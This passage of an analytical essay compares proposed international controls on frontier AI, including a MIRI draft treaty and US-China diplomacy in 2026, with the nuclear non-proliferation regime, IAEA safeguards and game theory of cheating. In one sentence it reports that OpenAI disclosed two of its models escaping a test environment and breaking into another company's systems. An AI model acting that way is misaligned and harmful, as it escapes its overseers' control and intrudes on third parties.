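With r = 3, the limit falls to one chip after ln 16 / ln 3 years, or about two and a half. With r = 10, it takes 1.2 years. After that, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say that doing so would be wrong even if it were possible. Other research on verification has hardly begun to address this problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors to further research.

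Gan points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that growing stocks of computing power also leave other states less time to respond to a secret project, because a project with more chips reaches the frozen frontier sooner. In Gan's worked example, this makes a pause between two rivals unsustainable after 18.9 months. The MIRI draft would allow its governing council to cap yearly AI chip production, but a cap would not stop algorithms from improving.

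The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on designing and manufacturing better AI chips. It also covers research on training one model across many scattered clusters, since this could let a group train a banned model on clusters that are each small enough to be legal. Officials would class each kind of research as either banned or permitted under monitoring. Member states could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

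A single discovery can also bring several years of progress at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Another approach to AI might need far less computing power from the start, and limits on large clusters would not restrict it.

Controlling chips does not automatically control this research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Eight is half the number that the draft allows anyone to own without monitoring. Chip controls still help in part, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes a cluster that inspectors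 could find. Controlling the rest of the research requires monitoring people.

Scher informally guesses that a legal ban would cut worldwide effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10% would mean that the fall from sixteen chips to one took about 25 years instead of two and a half. This is probably too optimistic, since a smaller field wastes less effort on duplicate work and a secret state project could employ some of the best researchers. The estimate also assumes that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it by the time any agreement takes effect, and they would be easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers.

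### AI without a line between civil and military use

Several critics think that no version of this scope can work, because AI has nothing like the nuclear line between peaceful and military use. A country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The United States has built agreements with nearly 50 countries around that distinction, as Klyman and Piliero explain in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024). They see no equivalent dividing step in AI, where a system that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

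In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, points out that inspectors can look for enrichment plants and bomb material, whereas a data centre that trains language models differs only in degree from one that forecasts the weather. Anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. There is also no natural place to set a limit on AI's ability. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that even a primitive bomb transforms a country's position, but the value of AI rises gradually as it improves.

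The dangerous AI systems are often the same ones used in medicine, science and business. A control narrow enough to spare those uses would therefore miss the dangerous systems, while one wide enough to catch them would forbid much of what makes AI worth having. Koonin doubts that any government could keep such a wide control in place, since its opponents would be oncologists, farmers and teachers rather than weapons scientists.

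In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher calls AI "very dual-use" and says that more powerful AI is directly more dangerous, but argues that governments already know how to do arms control and should apply it to AI. The draft regulates the scale of training and largely ignores its purpose, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a large general-purpose model was meant for medicine or war. They would still have to establish whether a cluster was training a model or running a finished one. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow network cables could let a company run its existing models while preventing it from training new ones.

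This answers a good part of Koonin's physical argument. From outside, training a model on a small rented cluster may well look like running a weather forecast, but the draft would let inspectors into the building and give them the training code. Klyman and Piliero themselves think governments could control who builds the most advanced models by controlling chips. The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is also not entirely clean. Centrifuges serve both purposes, and the usual boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, 20%, is a point people chose on a continuous scale.

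The reply is weaker on lost benefits. A ban on scale stops models that would have found new drugs along with those that would have designed weapons. It also works only if nobody has yet trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Once one exists, as Barnett argues, a control has to cover running models as well as training them, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. The chip rule would help a little. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, while sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so anyone running the full model on AI chips alone would need a monitored site, though smaller or compressed models could run without one.

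### What wide scope costs

The chip rules would directly affect few private individuals, but the research rules would cover people's work and conversations. Scher lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, including monitoring software on researchers' work devices, review of papers before publication, polygraph tests, search warrants and sting operations. Scher warns that, without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

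The number of people to watch depends on who can contribute to a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, attendance at the main AI conferences at 70,000, and the number of people with basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions or tens of millions. Today the companies' technical staff matter most. If research became cheaper or AI systems did more of it, the authorities would have to watch more people in the other two groups. This would intrude on more people's privacy, and the same changes would make chips harder to track.

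How much a permanent control harms science depends on how well officials can tell forbidden research from the rest. The authors call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and hope to do negligible damage outside AI, but they admit that the rules may have to be broad within it. Officials would often have to guess where a line of work might lead. The transformer first appeared in a 2017 paper on machine translation, so an exemption for specific applications might have allowed it.

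The draft would allow existing AI models to stay in use and make exceptions for areas such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. It would give up the benefits of more capable general models, which nobody can quantify in advance. Koonin lists better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields among the benefits at stake. Some of these could come from narrow systems that the draft permits, but people could still die because of the delay.

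Scher and colleagues respond to the objection about liberty by arguing that the alternative is worse. If a private company built an obedient superintelligence, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. To limit abuse of the control, they propose giving officials narrow powers, involving several countries and making the system more transparent. The comparison is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon. But if it is decades away, people would live under the monitoring all that time and gain little from it.

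### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known argument for accepting very wide scope. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his 2019 paper, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, and some are grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, and Bostrom puts this down to luck.

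The paper's main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would make the same discovery, and export controls would fail because the materials are everywhere. Threats of punishment would also fail, because some people would destroy a city whatever happened to them afterwards. Bostrom calls these people the apocalyptic residual and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people.

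A permanent control that covered almost everyone would not be enough. Missing one in a million of the world's eight billion people would leave 8,000 uncovered. If each of them independently had a 0.1% chance a year of carrying out an attack, the chance of at least one attack would be 99.97% every year.

The hypothesis is that technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every small group from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve global problems, and people have widely differing motives. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of the world's economic output that lasts over a decade.

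Escaping this would take policing good enough to intercept nearly every attack in preparation, and some form of global government, since a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that films and records them continuously while software looks for suspicious behaviour. Bostrom estimates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's income.

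Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He also does not conclude that the surveillance would be worth having. He acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a bad ideology might take permanent control of a world government. His argument supports wide scope only to the extent that the hypothesis is probable.

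The risk of abuse also builds up over time, just as the risk from an uncovered actor does. If a worldwide surveillance system had a 1% chance each year of coming under a tyrant's control, the chance over fifty years would be about 39%. A permanent control on that scale would be safer than the technology only if the technology were very dangerous and nothing narrower could contain it. Bostrom mentions narrower measures that might give partial protection, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. Monitoring under the MIRI draft would similarly start with a small number of large data centres, and could stay that narrow only as long as dangerous AI needed them.

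## Why powerful states would agree to it and uphold it

Under the MIRI draft, the two countries with the most advanced AI would stop first and then police everyone else. Nobody can force the United States or China to do either. Each government would have to decide that it was better off inside the agreement than outside, and reach the same decision every year, because it would always have the chance to cheat.

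### When a promise between rivals can hold

Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals each choose whether to keep to a limit or cheat, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one side's payoff for a single round.

| | The rival keeps the limit | The rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the limit | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Cheat | T = 5 | P = 1 |

T, the temptation, is the payoff for cheating while the rival keeps the limit. R is the reward when both keep it, P is the punishment when both cheat, and S is the payoff for keeping it while the rival cheats. If the two sides play only once, each does better by cheating whatever the other does. Both therefore cheat and get 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had kept the limit.

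Repetition gives a cheater something to lose. Suppose the rivals play every year, and each keeps the limit until the other cheats and then never cooperates again. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is low for a government that is impatient or doubts that the rivalry will last another year. Keeping the limit for good is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R / (1 − δ). Cheating brings T in the first year and P in every later year. Keeping the limit is at least as good if:

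R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ)

which rearranges to:

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If the temptation, T, rises to 20, the threshold becomes 17/19, or about 0.89. A perfectly patient government could keep the first agreement even with a 50% chance each year that the game would end, but could keep the second only if that chance were below about 11%. Slow detection raises both thresholds. If a cheater goes unnoticed for three years and so collects T three times, the thresholds become 0.79 and 0.96.

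Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. If each side expects the other to cheat, both still will.

The condition also assumes that the victim can retaliate. Some people expect superintelligence to give its first owner a lead that nobody can reverse. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, says the winner could gain unassailable military dominance and warns that coming second could mean annihilation. A cheater who gained such a lead would collect T every year instead of falling back to P, so cheating would be worth T / (1 − δ), which is more than R / (1 − δ) at any discount factor. A more patient government would be more tempted to cheat, because it cares more about the later years of dominance.

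Cooperation could still survive if cheating usually failed. Suppose a cheater wins outright with probability q, and otherwise gets caught in time and receives P from then on. Keeping the limit is the better choice if:

q ≤ (R − P) / (T − P)

With T = 20, this is 2/19, so the other side would have to stop about nine attempts in ten.

Winning might also be worth less than it appears. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability c that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and values that outcome at −100. The expected prize is then 20 − 120c, which falls below 3 once c is above about 14%. The game is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. The numbers are invented, but the example helps explain why people who agree about the rivalry between the United States and China can disagree about whether a deal is possible.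 Someone who thinks the winner would probably lose control sees much less temptation to cheat.

LawAI adds that a country falling behind in the race would have a reason to attack before its rival finished, and concludes that both countries would probably be better off calling off the race. That may well be true, but a stable agreement also requires that each side would lose by cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players would be better off if neither cheated, yet each still gains by cheating.

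### The bargain between the superpowers

The United States and the Soviet Union were still competing and building more warheads when they negotiated the NPT, but they agreed on keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), describe the result as collusion between the most powerful states to preserve a shared advantage.

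The United States and the Soviet Union both had good reasons to oppose new nuclear states. Such a state would be harder to coerce, might draw its protector into a war, and might lead its neighbours to want the bomb too. The Soviet Union particularly feared a West German bomb. The United States had been promoting a jointly run NATO nuclear fleet, which the Soviet Union saw as a way for West Germany to get nuclear weapons. Once the Americans dropped that plan, a treaty became possible, and in August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts in Geneva.

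Each superpower then worked to keep its own allies from acquiring nuclear weapons. According to Asterisk, the United States renewed its security guarantees to allies in Europe and Asia that renounced the bomb, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. The American guarantees were conditional. In the mid-1970s, American officials warned South Korea that buying a French plant for extracting plutonium would put the alliance at risk, and South Korea cancelled the purchase.

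Cooperation between the superpowers also made it hard for a state refused by one to turn to the other. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that Soviet satellites had spotted preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari desert. Western governments put pressure on South Africa, which abandoned the test site but went on to build its six warheads.

This kind of cooperation easily meets the repeated-game condition. A superpower that helped an ally get the bomb would have gained little, and its rival could have done the same for its own ally. Both superpowers expected to be around the next year to retaliate. They did much worse at limiting their own arsenals. According to Asterisk, they still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. They could cooperate to keep the bomb from other countries during an arms race partly because neither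 expected the other's next thousand warheads to decide the contest.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States had proposed much more ambitious controls in 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb. Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as his representative, presented the plan to the United Nations in June. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would destroy its bombs, but only after the system was working.

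The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and then set up controls. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent.

The order mattered because one side would have been exposed while it waited for the other. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have given up their monopoly in exchange for a promise they could not yet check.

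A better timetable might not have saved the plan. According to Asterisk, neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. Forty years later Andrei Gromyko, who had delivered the Soviet reply, wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the episode for lessons about later technologies, found in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that this support can be weak and cynical.

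The NPT required far less of the two superpowers. They kept their weapons and their vetoes, and most of the restrictions applied to states without nuclear weapons. By 1968 both had large arsenals, so the treaty did not leave either at the other's mercy.

A US-Chinese agreement to keep AI from everyone else would resemble the NPT. An agreement that also stopped the US and China themselves, as the MIRI draft would, looks more like the Baruch Plan and would face the same problem of who goes first. *The Coalition* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, instead compares the proposal to a defensive military coalition, which former enemies have sometimes formed against an urgent common threat. Britain and the Soviet Union did so in 1941, but Germany was already attacking both. With AI, governments would have to see the same urgency in a danger that came partly from their own companies.

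### What the other states got in return

States without nuclear weapons needed their own reasons to join. The treaty offered them civil nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament, and alliances outside the treaty protected some of them. Membership grew from 46 countries to 91 by 1975.

Civil nuclear technology was an awkward incentive for giving up nuclear weapons, because it could bring a country closer to building them. From the 1950s the United States shared reactors and training through its Atoms for Peace programme, partly to win influence, and this sped up the spread of nuclear skills. For AI, the leading countries could offer supervised access to computing power and safe models. They could withdraw that access if a state broke the rules, which is much harder to do with a reactor once it is running.

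The security guarantees gave allies another way to be safe, but most countries have no nuclear-armed protector, and weaker assurances have a poor record. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil in return for economic and security assistance. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to respect Ukraine's borders but did not promise to defend them. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Ukraine never had operational control of the warheads, so keeping them might not have protected it, but the invasion has made such promises harder to believe.

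Non-nuclear states also benefit from each other's restraint. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in 1967 and bans nuclear weapons from the region. Brazil and Argentina, for example, each have less reason to build a bomb if the other has none. This benefit does not depend on the nuclear-weapon states keeping their promises, which may be why the wider bargain has survived decades of complaints about those states.

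### The failed review conference of May 2026

The treaty's members normally meet every five years to review it. In May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York, diplomats from 130 states failed to agree on a final document for the third conference in a row. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the draft to a decision because he saw no consensus. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) quotes Viet calling a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

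The main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the American delegation insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran, and that Iran refused to accept it. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

Each side complained that the other had not kept its part of the bargain. Many states, including Western ones, wanted the conference to express concern that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Iran and some others replied that two nuclear-armed states had bombed facilities under IAEA safeguards in a country without nuclear weapons. If accepting inspectors does not protect a plant from attack, the promise of peaceful nuclear technology is worth less.

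An older promise dates from 1995, when members extended the treaty indefinitely and adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. That zone still does not exist. In 2015, the United States blocked the treaty review conference's final document over a proposed conference on the zone. Russia blocked the next review conference's final document, in 2022, over references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

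Many non-nuclear states complain most about the lack of progress on disarmament. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The indefinite extension of the NPT in 1995 weakened the non-nuclear states' position, because they could no longer threaten to let the NPT expire if the nuclear-weapon states failed to disarm.

Observers disagree about how much the latest failure reflects problems with the treaty itself. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) points out that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and thinks future ones should not focus on such issues. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses. The argument over Iran fits both accounts, since it was a regional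 dispute about an inspected state's obligations and what it gets in return. The treaty remains in force without a final document, and members at the conference still expressed general support for it.

### Would a US-Chinese coalition suit both countries?

Choussat proposes a coalition in which the United States and China would keep superintelligence from everyone else, partly by jointly monopolising AI hardware. Choussat argues that this would suit both countries because neither wants terrorists to have weapons of mass destruction, and the spread of superintelligence would threaten their shared dominance.

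In a later exchange with readers, Choussat gave further reasons to expect cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union restricted nuclear weapons even though they were further apart in ideology and trade than the United States and China are now. Relations between the United States and China also survived the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, when President Bush kept secret talks going despite public anger. Choussat is less sure that officials will understand the danger in time, and worries that lobbying by the chipmaker Nvidia could stop the American government from acting.

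The argument about terrorists is convincing. The United States and China would both lose from a cheap biological weapon, and they don't need to trust each other much to want to keep one from terrorists. But each would have to give up something different to join the coalition. The best open-weight model is Chinese, so China would have to stop its own companies from publishing their most capable models. The United States and its allies control most of the advanced chip supply, so a joint monopoly would give China a share of what American export controls are meant to deny it.

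The argument about shared dominance is weaker because it leaves out the race between the two members. The nuclear superpowers could leave their rivalry unresolved because neither could disarm the other by building more weapons. But if superintelligence let one country dominate everyone, that would include its partner. A coalition that only restrained outsiders would therefore do nothing about the threat each member feared most. It could still hold while AI was dangerous in the hands of terrorists but could not yet give one great power a decisive advantage over another.

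Some proposals, including the MIRI draft, would restrain the two leaders as well. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues for a verified US-Chinese deal to slow down. He thinks superintelligence will probably arrive within a few years and that every course the world might take by default is dangerous.

According to an essay from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American security think tank, China would cheat on any such deal. In the essay's account, American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in advanced models and hardware, so it would benefit from slowing everyone else while speeding up its own development.

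The difference in legal systems is a real problem. American courts, journalists and whistleblowers could expose a violation in the United States, and inspectors would have to make up for their absence in China. But the point about China being behind depends on China cheating successfully. If both countries really stopped, the United States would keep its lead, and China might be the one to object.

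### What the two governments agreed in 2026

At a three-day summit in Washington in September, President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

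Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at at least a year, and perhaps two. Raschka's comparison of open-weight and closed models suggests a much shorter lead, although American companies also have stronger models that they have not released. The size of the lead matters because a government that believes it is two years ahead has less reason to accept a limit.

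Officials spoke in similar terms before the next summit. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about their differences. Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

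Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). The next day, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump, but he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. At the same news conference he ranked the United States first in AI and China second, and said "there really is no third place", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). That is close to Choussat's picture of two leaders with a shared interest in keeping others out, although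 Trump was talking about winning a race.

The most specific result of the talks concerned weapons. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved, and that the agreement would not affect their competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA points out that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

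These steps require little sacrifice from either side. If neither government wants a misunderstanding, both can benefit from an incident channel without giving up any capability. Nothing the two governments have announced would limit the training of more powerful models. The tighter chip controls work against Choussat's joint monopoly, because they push China to build its own supply chain, which would be harder for the two countries to control together. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could still buy as it tried to replace them, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

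The channel could still lead to a larger agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, five years before the NPT. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026.

### What the AI companies have proposed

AI companies face the same dilemma as governments. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which argues that AI may soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the automation of AI research.

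The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one. Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted a neutral, government-backed body to check that a slowdown was real and to hold everyone to the same rules.

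The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of pacing development, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said pacing might be needed to give society time to adapt. Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

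On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more definite proposal. AI laboratories would agree on limits to how far their systems could exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options.

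Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became more capable. In the repeated game, that company would get the temptation payoff without visibly breaking the rules, so its rivals would have no agreed reason to retaliate.

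Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed the July statement. They disagree about what to measure, with Pachocki suggesting perplexity, but that is easier to settle than whether to have limits at all. A deal among American companies would still leave out their Chinese competitors, who were only months behind.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States and China, as well as countries that a two-power coalition would shut out. The announced topics do not include a limit on capability, which may make the compact easier to sign, but Trump's opposition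 to "globalist regulation" could still be an obstacle.

### The fairness objection

A control that lets some countries keep what it denies to others can be criticized as unfair. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, attacked the NPT in an essay called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He complained that a few states treated nuclear weapons as essential to their own security while telling everyone else to do without them.

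Supporters of the treaty can reply that nine nuclear-armed states are safer than thirty, even if the nine did nothing to deserve their position. Most non-nuclear states seem to accept some version of this argument, since they have stayed in the treaty. They also give up relatively little, because most have no military use for a bomb and can still generate nuclear power.

Countries shut out of advanced AI would lose much more. If superintelligence brought faster growth and better medicine, they would depend on the United States and China for both. They might also doubt that two countries with such an advantage would respect their independence. The MIRI draft is fairer in this respect because it would also stop the United States and China, although both would keep special powers over the thresholds.

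Some of the excluded countries could resist. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwanese and South Korean companies make many of the chips themselves. A US-Chinese hardware monopoly would need their cooperation, and they could demand a lot in return.

The leading countries could promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, as the nuclear-weapon states promised civil technology and disarmament under the NPT. But the excluded countries would need some way to respond if the leading countries broke that promise. NPT members can at least threaten to leave and build their own weapons. If superintelligence made its owners as dominant as some people expect, the excluded countries could not make such a threat and would have to rely on the owners' goodwill.

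## Finding a violation in time and agreeing that it is one

Governments that want a control to last still have to catch cheaters early enough to stop them. Somebody has to discover the violation, enough governments have to agree that it is one, and then they have to act. The cheater is working all this time. Breakout time is how long an actor needs to reach the forbidden capability once it decides to break the rules, so a control can stop that actor only if:

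detection time + decision time + action time < breakout time

Suppose a state needs twelve months to build a bomb. If inspectors take three months to notice the violation and governments take six to agree that it is one, governments have three months left to act. If better centrifuges cut the twelve months to eight, they have no time left, even though inspectors and diplomats work as fast as before.

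### How the IAEA measures time and material

The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium enriched to 20% or more, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction.

The agency also estimates conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn its material into metal bomb parts. It assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else. The timeliness goals in the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary set how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

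| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For the most dangerous materials, the detection goal is longer than the conversion time. A state that was fully prepared could make the bomb's metal parts before inspectors were due to notice anything missing, although it would still have to assemble the bomb.

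### Why 60% enrichment is so close to a bomb

Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To reach 90% uranium-235, the level usually called weapons-grade, a plant has to remove about 992 of the others. By the time the uranium is at 60%, the plant has already removed about 988 of them.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). If a plant turns a mass F of feed into P of product and W of leftovers, with uranium-235 fractions f, p and w, the work is:

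SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The table applies this to producing one significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90%, about 28 kg, in a plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year. For each starting enrichment, it assumes a separate enrichment level for the leftover uranium (the tails).

| Starting level | Level of leftovers | Work needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
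| Natural (0.7%) | 0.3% | 5,360 SWU | 13 months |
| 5% | 0.7% | 1,200 SWU | 87 days |
| 20% | 5% | 260 SWU | 19 days |
| 60% | 20% | 62 SWU | 4 to 5 days |

A state with enough 60% uranium could enrich it further in under a week and convert it for use in a bomb in another one to three weeks, for a total of about 12 to 26 days. Rearranging the centrifuges would add some time. But the state might be able to skip the further enrichment, since the IAEA classes any uranium at 20% or above as usable in a bomb without it. Iran was enriching to 60% before Israel and the United States bombed its plants in June 2025.

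### What inspectors missed in Iraq

These timetables help only if inspectors know where to look. Iraq was a member of the NPT, and before the 1991 Gulf War inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the material Iraq had declared and found it in order. Iraqi scientists were meanwhile working on enriching uranium for a bomb in other buildings on the same site and at undeclared sites.

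After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers to search the country. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Without the war, the inspectors might not have found the programme until Iraq had a weapon.

In 1993 the IAEA began a project called Programme 93+2 to check that a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. Existing agreements allowed some of the new measures, such as swabbing for traces of uranium at places inspectors already visited. The rest needed new legal powers, so in 1997 the agency adopted a model for the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to accept.

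A state that accepts the Protocol has to report on its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts and its research on making nuclear fuel, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can also ask to visit other places to resolve a question. The state may restrict what inspectors see to protect secrets, as long as they can still answer the question they came to resolve.

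Without the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can vouch only for the material a state has declared. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, counted 45 countries in this position around 2022. In the year to June 2022, the agency carried out 2,262 ordinary inspections but used the access granted by the Protocol only 140 times.

Concealment may also improve. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a race between technologies for hiding nuclear work and technologies for detecting it. The model assumes that AI speeds up concealment smoothly while detection improves in steps, so detection sometimes falls behind. It shows how this could happen, but the result depends on the assumed growth rates.

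### Who decides that a state has broken the rules

A suspicious measurement is rarely enough to prove a violation. When IAEA inspectors check accounts by sampling, they usually accept up to a 5% chance of a false alarm. At their stricter setting, they aim for a 90% chance of detecting a real diversion. If they test 100 plants and one is diverting material, they should expect about five false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so each alarm has only about a 15% chance of being real.

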